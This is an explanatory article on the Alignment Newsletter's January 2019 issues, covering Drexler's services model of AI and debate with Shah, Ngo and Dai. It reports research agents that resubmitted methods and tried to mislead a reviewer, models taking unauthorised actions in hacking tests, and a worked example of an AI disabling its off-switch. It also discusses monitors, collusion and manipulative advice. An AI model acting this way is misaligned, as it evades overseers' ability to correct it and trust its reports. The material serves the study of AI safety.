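# The Alignment Newsletter in January 2019: Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and Issues 40 to 43

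## The newsletter, its four January issues and the agent-centred view of AI risk

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah founded it in 2018 as a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). In January 2019 he published issues 40 to 43. Issue 40 led with *Reframing Superintelligence*, a very long report by Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected general AI capability to arrive as a growing collection of services, each limited to its own task, and thought it need not take the form of a single agent with a long-term goal. Much of the existing writing on AI risk assumed such an agent, often without saying so.

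### How the newsletter worked

The newsletter started at a CHAI seminar, where someone proposed that the researchers take turns collecting new papers for each other. Shah was already doing this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. After nearly two months of internal emails, he made the newsletter public. The first issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. By the second issue, it had 141 subscribers.

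The newsletter had 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019, by Shah's count. It had 689 around issue 31, the previous autumn, so the January figure was somewhere in between. Just over half of subscribers typically opened an issue. Shah estimated that at most 100 to 200 subscribers were researchers in AI safety and strategy, and he was puzzled by the rest. Of 25 names he drew at random, six were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, and he could not trace another five. The list had over 2,400 subscribers in April 2021 and over 2,600 in May 2022, according to successive versions of the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

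Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who became one of Drexler's critics that January, had been writing summaries for the newsletter since September 2018. Dan Hendrycks joined soon after him. Each issue took the three of them 15 to 20 hours in total, most of it Shah's time. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), by September 2019 there were eight active summarisers, who could choose to be paid. The archive is on Shah's website and on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Shah's full list of issues, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), ends at number 173, from July 2022.

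Each issue opened with a few highlights, followed by shorter entries sorted by topic. Works without summaries were listed by title only. Many summaries had a separate paragraph below them headed "Rohin's opinion". Shah thought these opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because people who write papers tend to believe in their own ideas, and readers benefit from the view of a researcher who was not involved in the work.

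He had also decided at the outset to keep strong criticism of particular research out of the newsletter and to make it on the forum or in person instead. A mild opinion in an issue is therefore weak evidence that he had no serious objections. He summarised his own posts without adding an opinion, which worried him, but he saw no easy way to fix this. The missing opinions matter for issue 40, which summarised two of his posts on the question Drexler had raised.

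### The issues of January 2019

Issue 40 came out on 8 January. Shah judged Drexler's report too large to summarise in an email, so he wrote a separate post about it and copied the post's description of the model into the newsletter, without the implications or criticism. He also told newsletter readers that he broadly agreed with the model, apart from "a few nitpicks", but was unsure how it should change research.

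Issue 40 was the only one of the four to lead with Drexler. Issue 41 came out late, on 17 January, because Shah had hoped to include some posts but found he did not yet understand them well enough. It led with Abram Demski's proposal for AI that acts only with a person's informed consent. It also listed Ngo's reply to Drexler, which Shah recommended because it went further into the dispute than his own summary. Issue 42, Shah's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* (2019), appeared between 20 January, the date of a post it covers, and 29 January. It led with a podcast with the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a paper on how robots should model people. *Alignment Newsletter #43* (Shah, 2019), published on 29 January, led with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and an essay by Ngo on why AI safety matters.

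### The argument from a maximising agent

Ngo wrote that essay, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), after noticing at a conference how much people's reasons for concern varied. He counted at least six distinct arguments and held that one could believe any of them without the others. The first, which Shah called the classic argument, concerns an AGI agent, a single integrated system that can learn any task and pursues a long-term goal. The argument can be laid out in four steps.

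1. *A sufficiently capable system maximises expected utility.* It has a utility function U that gives every outcome a score, and it picks the action a for which the sum of P(o | a) × U(o), taken over all outcomes o, is largest. The support for this step comes from what are known as coherence arguments. As Shah explained in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, anyone who departs from the theory is following a dominated strategy: some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation does strictly better. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance, will pay a little for each swap and end up holding what they started with. A superintelligent system, the reasoning goes, would not leave money on the table like that.
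2. *The utility function is slightly wrong.* People cannot write down everything they care about, and a function that omits something they value can score a terrible outcome highly. Goodhart's law makes this worse. A measure that tracks what people want under ordinary conditions tends to stop tracking it once a powerful system pushes hard on the measure.
3. *Convergent instrumental subgoals follow.* These are aims that help with almost any long-term goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, gives the stock case of a machine that wants only to make paperclips and so might gather resources, improve itself and take steps to avoid being turned off. He credits the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro.
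4. *Humans lose control.* People notice the mistake in the goal and try to correct it, but the system has reason to prevent them and, by assumption, is better at getting its way. In Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* (2020) the traditional worry is that so much optimisation produces extreme outcomes that normal engineering cannot handle.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the third step. Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory and its utility is the number of clips it ever makes, but its owners want only about a million. If the AI leaves its off-switch alone, there is a 90% chance that the owners stop it at one million clips and a 10% chance that they forget and it goes on to make 100 million. The expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 million. If it first disables the switch, there is a 20% chance that the owners catch it and it makes nothing, and an 80% chance that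 it makes the full 100 million. The expected total is then 80 million, so the AI disables the switch. It does so without malice, and the calculation would be the same if it made stamps instead of paperclips, which is why avoiding shutdown counts as a convergent subgoal.

Now suppose the AI cares only about clips made by tonight. It can make 5,000 by then, and its owners have no plans to stop it today. Tampering with the switch would gain it nothing and carry the same 20% risk of ending with none, which would reduce the expected number from 5,000 to 4,000, so it leaves the switch alone. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how far into the future the AI's goal extends, and a defender of the classic argument has to show that powerful AI will have long-term goals.

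### Whether anyone has to build such an agent

Shah took this up in a series of posts called *Value Learning*, whose second chapter re-examines the case for giving an AI a utility function. He found "utility maximisation" too loose a term, since anything can be described as maximising some utility function. He preferred to speak of "goal-directed" agents, roughly those that choose actions because they expect them to bring about some outcome, usually over a long horizon. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, commenting on one of the posts, gave the example of a screwdriver that perfectly optimises for passing on the force somebody applies to it. Shah replied that he had made the same argument two posts earlier. Coherence arguments show how an agent that already has goals can avoid undermining them, but not that an intelligent system must have goals, and a programmer can write one that selects its actions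 in some other way.

The boundary of goal-directedness is blurry even with a definition. Shah considered an assistant that pursues X because its user wants X, and switches to Y when the user does. He thought it was distinctly less goal-directed than an AI that simply wants X, because it would lack some of the usual instrumental subgoals. In the same discussion, he conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for the property he meant.

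If mathematics forced every superintelligent system to be goal-directed, the only route to safety would be to give it exactly the right goal. But if goal-directed systems arise because people choose to build them, researchers can look for other designs that do the same work and try to persuade developers to use them. In "Will humans build goal-directed agents?", the first of the two posts that issue 40 summarised, Shah therefore went through five other reasons to expect goal-directed AI.

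The first argument is that people have goals and will want AI that helps to achieve them. Shah partly agreed, but thought this showed only that the human and the AI together will be directed at a goal. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. He thought this would probably still be unsafe if the AI were a very powerful optimiser. He also accepted that once the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the best course is probably to delegate most decisions to it, and the AI may then look goal-directed.

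Shah conceded the most on performance. He mostly accepted that searching for whatever achieves a goal is one of the few known ways for a machine to do better than people, and that it can find moves nobody had thought of, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's Go match. But he answered that other methods might also exceed human ability. A system could learn how humans reason and then reason for longer than any human could, or it could stay uncertain about its goal and ask when the options differ a lot.

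Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, seems in theory to be the clearest case of goal-directed behaviour, because the agent's formal objective is to maximise reward for the rest of time. Shah replied that the agents of the day mostly repeated what had worked before and did not cope well outside their training. They also learned in episodes, so he expected them to optimise for the current episode at most. To train a chief executive this way, a developer would have to let the system run many companies from start to finish. A commenter objected that training might produce an inner optimiser, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that its goal might extend past the end of the episode. The answer in the thread was that training would eliminate such a system, because it would earn no reward now if it spent the episode making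 money to use later. Of Shah's five replies, this one depends most on the state of the technology in January 2019.

Shah found the remaining two arguments less convincing. The first is that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed, but this is a correlation from a sample of one, or slightly more if octopuses are included. All of these creatures also evolved, so he took the correlation mainly as a reason to be wary of building AI by evolutionary search. The second is that some people favour goal-directed agents because they are predictable. For example, anyone can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur without knowing which moves he will play. Shah did not see the appeal, because if such agents tend to cause catastrophes, their predictability only makes the catastrophe easier to foresee.

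Together, the five arguments persuaded him that people would probably build goal-directed AI by default, mostly for economic reasons. But he wrote in issue 40 that those reasons lack "the force of a theorem", and he did not accept that people had to build it.

Shah published the second post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), on 7 January. In it he described how the assumption had shaped his research. He had entered the field believing that the task was to find the right utility function, and had worked on inferring people's values from their behaviour. Since writers rarely stated the assumption, he had found it hard to notice, let alone question. He then named three kinds of system to which the assumption might not apply. One takes instructions in ordinary language and has enough common sense to know that its user would not want it to block the next instruction. Another is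 corrigible, meaning disposed to help its overseers and accept their correction. The third is Drexler's collection of services, in which one service might spend an hour drawing up a plan and another carry out the next step.

One can describe each of these as maximising something, but Shah resisted doing so because it invites the old reply that a slight error in the goal would be disastrous. He hoped for systems that behave well because of how they reason, so that the question of a slightly wrong utility function does not arise. He said he did not know how to build one. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, supports part of this hope on different grounds. It argues that an AI that follows instructions safely can tolerate much more error in its motivations, because what matters most is that it rejects certain actions, whatever long-term outcomes it might prefer.

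Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the Alignment Forum, commented that he was about equally pessimistic about both approaches. He argued that goal-directed agents at least have a body of theory behind them, whereas nobody knew whether a theory of corrigibility was possible. Shah agreed that this was the biggest drawback of the alternatives, though he expected an informal solution to be enough. Dai also noted that human overseers can be manipulated or corrupted, and that a system that depends on them has the same weakness. When Shah answered that any goal must come from humans too, Dai suggested aiming the AI at what idealised humans would want, since real humans might go wrong before they could defer to anyone wiser. Shah agreed that this could work for a goal-directed system and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could do anything similar.

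Dai's other argument was economic. He thought that goal-directed agents are efficient by default, while any alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and competition may push it back towards a goal-directed agent anyway. Shah said this shifted his view significantly, but added that a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, which makes it easier for alternatives to compete. That won't help unless the people building AI believe the danger is real, and Shah could say only that he was hopeful of convincing them.

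## How Drexler's services model works

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers already build AI as services, that they can keep doing so past human ability, and that this route is also safer. His model is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice. He expected competition to favour services, whereas Dai feared it would push developers back towards goal-directed agents. Drexler wrote the report as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018. It runs to about 210 pages in 40 sections, many of which approach the same few points from different directions.

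### From a research problem to a service

The model starts with ordinary AI research. In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) wrote that researchers choose a problem, define a space of systems to search, write an objective that scores each candidate, and run an optimisation method to find one that scores well. To build a translator, for example, they might search over possible settings of a neural network and score each by how closely its output matches human translations. The product is a service, which is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time.

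Drexler hypothesized that advances in AI will let people automate every human task bit by bit. If so, they will also let people automate all of AI research, because the parts that people still do are human tasks. He could point to early cases from 2017, when programs searched for better network designs and better training algorithms. People still had to define what those programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to need human insight "for some time to come".

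If an automated search finds a better network design, developers can use it to build a better search program, which may find still better designs. Drexler thought this recursive technological improvement could become fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. One program produces another, and the new version replaces the old once it has passed its tests, so no program has to rewrite itself.

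He saw no useful role for a self-modifying agent in this. The jobs in AI research, such as chip design, benchmark building and architecture search, are only loosely connected, and none of them requires competence at everything. An agent that could improve itself to a superhuman level would first need the skills of an AI developer. Its owners could use those skills in their existing research immediately, without building them into an agent.

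Services also have the advantage of pooled experience. If N self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/N. Drexler thought a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete.

### How the collection becomes general

Each service does only a small part of what people want done. A translation service, for example, cannot drive a car. But creating a new service is also a task that a service can perform, so the collection can respond to any request by building whatever it lacks. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), and he equated the "C" in CAIS with the "G" in AGI.

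Suppose a health ministry wants to translate medical leaflets into a language with few speakers and little written text, and no existing service covers it. A service that interprets requests asks the ministry which dialect it needs and how serious a mistake about a dose would be. A design service then looks for parts to reuse, and would probably start from a network that already translates other languages. Drexler cited a Google system that translated 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number as a model for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside that network whatever their language, which should help when adding a language with few texts.

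A training service adapts the network under an objective that rewards accuracy and penalizes computing time. A second service then searches for sentences the translator gets wrong, and a third, trained on records of what people object to, flags wording that patients might find offensive. The ministry checks some samples and approves a release. The released translator is a fixed program that turns one string of text into another, and it doesn't contain the services that built it. When nurses correct its mistakes, the corrections go to a central development service, which trains and tests the next version.

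Drexler defined the collection to cover every task, so the completed collection could do anything an AGI agent could. He acknowledged this, and said that anyone who disagreed had either misunderstood the model or thought it infeasible or incoherent. The definition leaves open whether developers can build a service-creating service that can handle hard tasks, and whether they can do it before somebody builds an AGI agent.

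### Why services might be safer

Drexler's safety argument begins with the same point as the paperclip example, in which a machine that cared only about tonight's output had no reason to disable its off-switch. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler observed that it equally allows a brilliant machine whose only goal is to translate one sentence. Shah's summary adds that such a machine can still develop convergent instrumental subgoals if they help with the task before the task reaches its limit.

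Drexler also disputed the idea that stronger optimisation makes a system more dangerous. Engineers who optimise a vehicle for speed end up with a racing car, which is useless as a bus. Similarly, an objective that penalises computing should strip out abilities that a task does not need. Suppose, for illustration, that developers score translators by quality minus a penalty for computing. A plain translator earns 90 for quality and loses 10 for computing, so it scores 80. A rival that can also make long-term plans translates equally well but loses 14, so it scores 76. If planning raised its quality to 96, however, it would score 82 and win. Optimisation therefore removes abilities that use computing without improving the result. That may be enough to keep long-term planning out of translators, but a service that manages a company needs to plan, and optimisation will make it better at planning.

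Drexler also separates competence from learning. A surgeon who could not form new memories might still operate brilliantly, and a program can likewise perform a task without learning from it. Developers can therefore test a fixed version and expect it not to change. Shah thought this missed the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while in use. Even a system with fixed settings can do that if it has an external memory.

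Drexler expected neural networks to remain hard to interpret, so he looked for ways to control what passes between them. A component cannot pass on information it never received, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also supply an ability from outside, which removes the pressure on a component to develop its own version and makes each use of that ability visible. They can also monitor which services a system calls. A system that organises food production may reasonably call a cooking service, but a request about making nerve poisons should raise an alarm.

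Services can also check each other, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. The standard objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against their users. Drexler thought collusion would be fragile among many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, especially if they kept no memory of earlier rounds and any critic could expose the others. By his account, similarity makes collusion easier, so this safeguard is weaker if the critics are copies of the system they judge.

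Before acting, a planning service could also check its plan with a model that predicts human approval. Developers could train the model on news, fiction, law and advice columns, which are full of people reacting to what other people do. Drexler noted that the model predicts how people would react to an outcome, but something else has to predict the outcome. The check would therefore miss a plan's unforeseen side effects.

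Services that give advice can manipulate their clients. Let v be the value of a plan if the client follows it, and p the chance that the client does. A service that maximises p × v can raise its score by making its advice more persuasive. For example, a candid plan with v = 60 and p = 0.5 scores 30, while a flattering one with v = 50 and p = 0.9 scores 45. Drexler proposed scoring advice on v alone, so that the candid plan scores higher. He conceded that developers who compete for customers may reward persuasiveness anyway.

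Drexler thought people could oversee the research without slowing it down. They can set its aims and monitor it from outside the loop in which programs improve algorithms. Building an application takes more of their time, but guiding that work is part of making something useful.

### The dangers Drexler admitted

Drexler devoted a section to the risks of his own model. Services will carry out harmful requests as readily as good ones. He also expected somebody to build an AGI agent eventually unless others prevented it, because many people want one and advanced services would make it easier to build. He hoped that defences prepared in advance could contain such agents.

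Some harmful services will be popular. He gave the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose training rewarded long conversations and emotionally supportive relationships. A badly chosen objective alone could cause worse harm. If somebody gave a reinforcement learning system internet access and told it to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts, it might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid.

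The collection of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he called for more study of when services might combine in this way. He did distinguish an agent's will from what he called tropisms, the drift of a whole system towards more resources and better technology. The world economy drifts this way today without a single plan. This answers the claim that every powerful system must be an agent, although an economy can still do a lot of damage.

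### Comparing a computer with the brain

In his last section, Drexler compared the brain with a machine that runs at 1 PFLOP/s, or 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. He saw substantial reason to think that affordable hardware could already support superintelligence. If so, better software might be all that is missing, and automated research could have large effects quickly.

He estimated ratios from particular tasks, and speech recognition illustrates the method. If a machine needs about 1 GFLOP/s, or 10^9 operations a second, to transcribe speech as fast as people talk, the job takes 10^9 / 10^15, or a millionth, of the large machine's capacity. If the same job occupies about a thousandth of the brain, the large machine would have about 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 1,000 times the brain's capacity.

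Engineers can measure the machine's share, but the brain's share is much harder to determine. If the job occupied only a hundred-thousandth of the brain, the ratio would fall to 10, and below a millionth the machine would lose its lead. The two also may not be doing the same job, since a listener follows the meaning and notices the speaker's mood, which a program that only transcribes does not do. The comparison also concerns the computation needed to run a trained system. Training takes far more, though Drexler argued that this does little to weaken the conclusion.

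### Automated research in 2026

By 2026, AI agents could carry out some research projects from literature review to final test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

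The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents did just as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from a human idea, which suggests that they did not need experts to choose one for them.

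One experiment came close to Drexler's loop, in which AI improves the next AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Much of this fits Drexler's forecast. He expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, and here people chose the faults and the benchmarks while programs searched for methods. As in his model, the set-up separates proposers, monitors and evaluators and limits the channels between them. But Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor that approved its code, so the check lacked the diversity that his argument against collusion relies on. Although each agent started every round afresh,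 it kept a file of what it had tried, so it could build on experience without any change to its settings, much as Shah had warned.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. The task was bounded, but deceiving the reviewer would have helped with it, which is the exception in Shah's summary. Giving a system a bounded task evidently does not guarantee limits on how it completes the task. Fortune (2026) reported more serious cases, in which models at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. Some of these actions caused or could have caused real harm.

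The agents could use benchmarks to check whether a method had worked, but a lot of safety research offers no such signal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers preferred. Predicting these preferences is a hard case for Drexler's models of human approval. The researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The clearest judgements yielded 92 pairs of proposals, on which the estimated human agreement was 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and nearly all the models were statistically close to guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the results are weak evidence about which model is better.

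*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness in proposing research. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers in four areas of computing later published. The models were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. The agents that fixed faults in small models could partly make up for poor judgement by trying many methods and keeping the best, but that is much harder when a trial takes months or when nobody can tell whether it succeeded.

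Adding more critics may not solve this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. The research might look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and AI reviewers miss, leading developers to trust an unsafe system. Drexler's testing services protect only against errors that at least one of them can recognise.

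In 2019 Drexler described the pace of automated AI development as "readily controlled", with no obvious limits. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in full in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. By September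 more than 1,300 people had signed, according to Fortune.

The signatories worried that no company or country would slow down alone. Drexler's answer to competitive pressure was that people can guide and monitor fast research without delaying it. That may help a developer keep its own research under control, but it doesn't give anyone a way to slow a rival.

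## Whether unified agents would replace services: Shah, Dai and Ngo

Competition could also undo Drexler's model. If a single integrated system does a job better than a collection of services, customers will choose it, and the safety advantages of services will be lost. Shah expected this to happen one task at a time. Ngo thought that services strong enough to compete would no longer be safe, and Dai doubted that a world of services would last long enough for anyone to prepare for what came next.

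### Shah's forecast and Drexler's reply

Shah accepted that services would probably come first. In his summary of Drexler, he wrote that structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. He also thought Drexler's model was more likely than any single rival, because it extends existing trends and most rivals need something new, such as a complete map of a brain. He did not think it was more likely than all the rivals combined.

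He disagreed about what would happen next. He expected a modular system to come first for any particular task, and an integrated one to gradually replace it as data, computing power and model capacity grew. By then, developers might be using modular systems for harder tasks. He had concluded from deep learning that end-to-end training, which trains one system on the whole task instead of assembling separately built parts, works better wherever it is possible. It had already proved better in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

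After some emails with Drexler, Shah reduced the dispute to two questions: whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals, as in the classic argument for AI risk. He and Drexler clearly disagreed about modularity, but he was less sure that they disagreed about goals. He thought even integrated systems might well specialise in bounded tasks and never search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried about systems that learn or plan while in use, and about inner optimisers, whose goals may differ from the ones their developers trained them on. He did not know Drexler's view of inner optimisers.

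One commenter asked why the choice had to be all or nothing. For example, a language model could supply its representation of a text to a classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translator. Developers could feed the errors of all three back into the shared model, training the whole network together while keeping the products separate. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to interpret as the services adapted to each other, so that the remaining boundaries between services would reveal less about what was going on.

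Drexler replied to Shah that the supposed efficiency of a unified agent is an "illusion of simplicity". He argued that an agent that improves itself has to do everything that automated AI research does, and an agent that can perform any task needs the equivalent of every service, plus some way to coordinate them. Treating all this as one agent only hides the complexity. In the report, Drexler added that no single service needs every ability, so it is hard to see what anyone gains by compressing them all into one system. He had no objection to end-to-end training within particular components.

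This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a unified agent would be simple. It works less well against Shah, who can accept that the complexity remains and still expect training to handle it better than people do. The designer of a modular system has to choose the parts and what passes between them, whereas training can find arrangements no designer would have thought of. Whether those arrangements are better depends on how good the designer's choices were and how much data there is.

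### The driving study

Issue 42 covered an experiment that Shah linked to this forecast. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), simulated a robot car that starts behind a human driver and wants to get ahead. They made the robot care ten times as much about forward progress as the driver did. Its best plan was to edge slightly out of its lane and make the driver give way, so it had to anticipate how the driver would react. They compared three algorithms:

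- *Theory of mind.* The robot assumes that the driver maximises a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as distance from other cars and position in the lane. It learns the weights from recorded driving, predicts how the driver would respond to each plan, and chooses the plan that suits it best.
- *Black box.* A neural network learns to predict the driver's actions without any assumption about the reasons for them. The robot then plans with these predictions.
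- *Model-free learning.* The robot makes no predictions about the driver. It learns by trial and error what to do in each situation.

The researchers measured the robot's reward in 25 test environments. They trained the theory-of-mind and black-box methods 30 times for each amount of data, but the model-free method only once, because it needed so much more data.

Theory of mind scored highest and needed the least data when the driver behaved exactly as it assumed. A black box trained on the same recordings never learned to pass, probably because the robot's own plans led to situations missing from the recordings. Errors also accumulate over a plan. If the network has an error rate of ε on its test data, its errors over T steps can grow in proportion to εT², so a plan twice as long can have four times the error. A version that kept collecting data while the robot drove performed nearly as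 well as theory of mind, but needed about 100 times as much data. Model-free learning needed several orders of magnitude more data than that and still did worse.

The researchers then changed the driver so that the assumptions behind theory of mind were wrong, and compared that approach with the black box that kept collecting data.

| Change to the simulated driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots, dislikes cars in its blind spots, or swerves as soon as the robot angles towards its lane | Theory of mind stays ahead in all three cases |
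| Can turn and accelerate only half as hard | Both score lower, and theory of mind stays ahead |
| Minds cars beside it more than cars behind it | Black box overtakes after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box overtakes at 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes close behind | Black box does far better |

When the researchers trained both methods on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, theory of mind also scored higher every time.

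In *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Shah warned against reading too much into the failure of model-free learning. The other two methods knew exactly how the cars would move, while the model-free one had to learn this from scratch, so it was not "an apples-to-apples comparison". He compared theory of mind with the black box instead, since both had to learn about the driver. The method with more built-in structure did better when data was scarce, but the less structured one eventually did better with plentiful data. He cited this kind of effect as a major reason to expect integrated systems to replace modular ones.

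The study supports him less than this suggests. Both of the methods he compared are modular, because they keep prediction separate from planning, and the only end-to-end method performed worst. The black box overtook theory of mind only when theory of mind's built-in assumptions were badly wrong. When those assumptions were right, extra data brought the black box close to theory of mind but never past it. If services behave similarly, integrated systems will outperform them where people have divided up a task badly, but may not where people have divided it well, even with more data. The evidence comes from one simulated road, and Choudhury and colleagues advised treating it with caution.

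### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo thought people would often divide tasks badly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several conversations with Drexler, he framed his objections as a dilemma in which more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He agreed with much of the forecast. For example, AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as people do. If the same happened in most professions, society could change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way the classic argument describes.

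He used the essay he was writing as an example of why weak services are hard to combine. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time, and he revised it continually as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He had no objection to modules as such, but thought it would be very uncompetitive to require people to specify or even understand them. And if many services need the same abilities, it is probably more efficient to put those abilities in one system that picks up new tasks quickly.

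Powerful services raise a different problem, because something has to combine them for each new task. This coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and have to carry out plans over long periods, so it would be much harder to keep bounded than a translator. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too. Shah said he would make the same argument, and agreed that the crux was how far complex tasks can be broken into parts.

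Ngo also asked whether a service would seize extra resources if they helped with its bounded task. Shah said it would, but he hoped that no service could seize many resources and use them before its time ran out. That is plausible for a service that translates one sentence, but a service that runs a company for a year would have plenty of time.

Companies may want such a service. Ngo expected them to remove people who slow things down, including a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's advice. He expected them then to merge their systems under a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Shah expected people to keep control of important decisions, much as he followed Google Maps but checked that it wasn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the chief executive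 and the humans would be the board.

They also disagreed about which precedent to reason from. Ngo started from humans, who are the only known general intelligence and are individuals with open-ended goals. Evolution produced them by a partly random search, and he thought AI research might work similarly. Shah gave more weight to how earlier technologies had come about. Ngo answered that no earlier technology had been a distributed system able to do every human task either. Shah called this "reference class tennis", but agreed that evolution deserved some weight. Another commenter pointed out that a search produces whatever it selects for. Evolution selected for reproduction, while AI researchers select programs that make money or impress other researchers. Their search will favour services while services sell, and agents once customers want them.

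Ngo was less confident about his last objection, which concerned research priorities. If AGI agents are much more dangerous than services, modest progress on agents may be worth more than great progress on services. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. Shah replied that one person was working on services and tens to hundreds on AGI agents, so services might still deserve more attention.

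Even a correct services model would leave many reasons for concern. In issue 43, Shah summarised the six arguments for AI safety that Ngo had distinguished:

1. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal is dangerous, which is the classic argument.
2. Nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal reliably. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans do not pursue it single-mindedly.
3. AI systems will gradually become the main actors in the economy, and people will no longer understand their decisions well enough to correct them.
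4. A good future depends on hard philosophical problems that people cannot yet solve.
5. People may misuse AI, or fail to coordinate and so develop ever more destructive weapons.
6. AI will have a large impact, so people should make sure that it is a good one.

Ngo said that the services model, if accurate, would greatly weaken the arguments about wrong goals and about giving AI a chosen goal, somewhat weaken the argument about AI gradually taking over the economy, and have little effect on the rest. Shah was probably most worried about the first two arguments, so he had more to gain than most people if Drexler was right.

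### Dai's question about time

In section 32 of his report, Drexler argued that a well-prepared world could survive superintelligent agents that do not share human values. Superintelligent services would arrive before AGI agents, so people could use them in the meantime to simulate attacks, design defences and watch for physical threats. Dai asked how there would be time for this, since someone could combine services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as the services were good enough.

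Shah suspected Drexler would say that an AGI agent would not be much more capable than the services around it, so nobody could take over the world by building one quickly. Dai replied that ordinary policing and military defence would then be enough, and the report would not need a special plan. He thought the claim that AGI agents would arrive later than services depended on Drexler's remark that agents, unlike services, require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah said one reason to believe this was that every existing technique produced systems with a bounded time horizon, and it was unclear how to get long-term planning out of them. Dai answered that it was also unclear how to build many other services, so he saw no reason for this breakthrough to come last.

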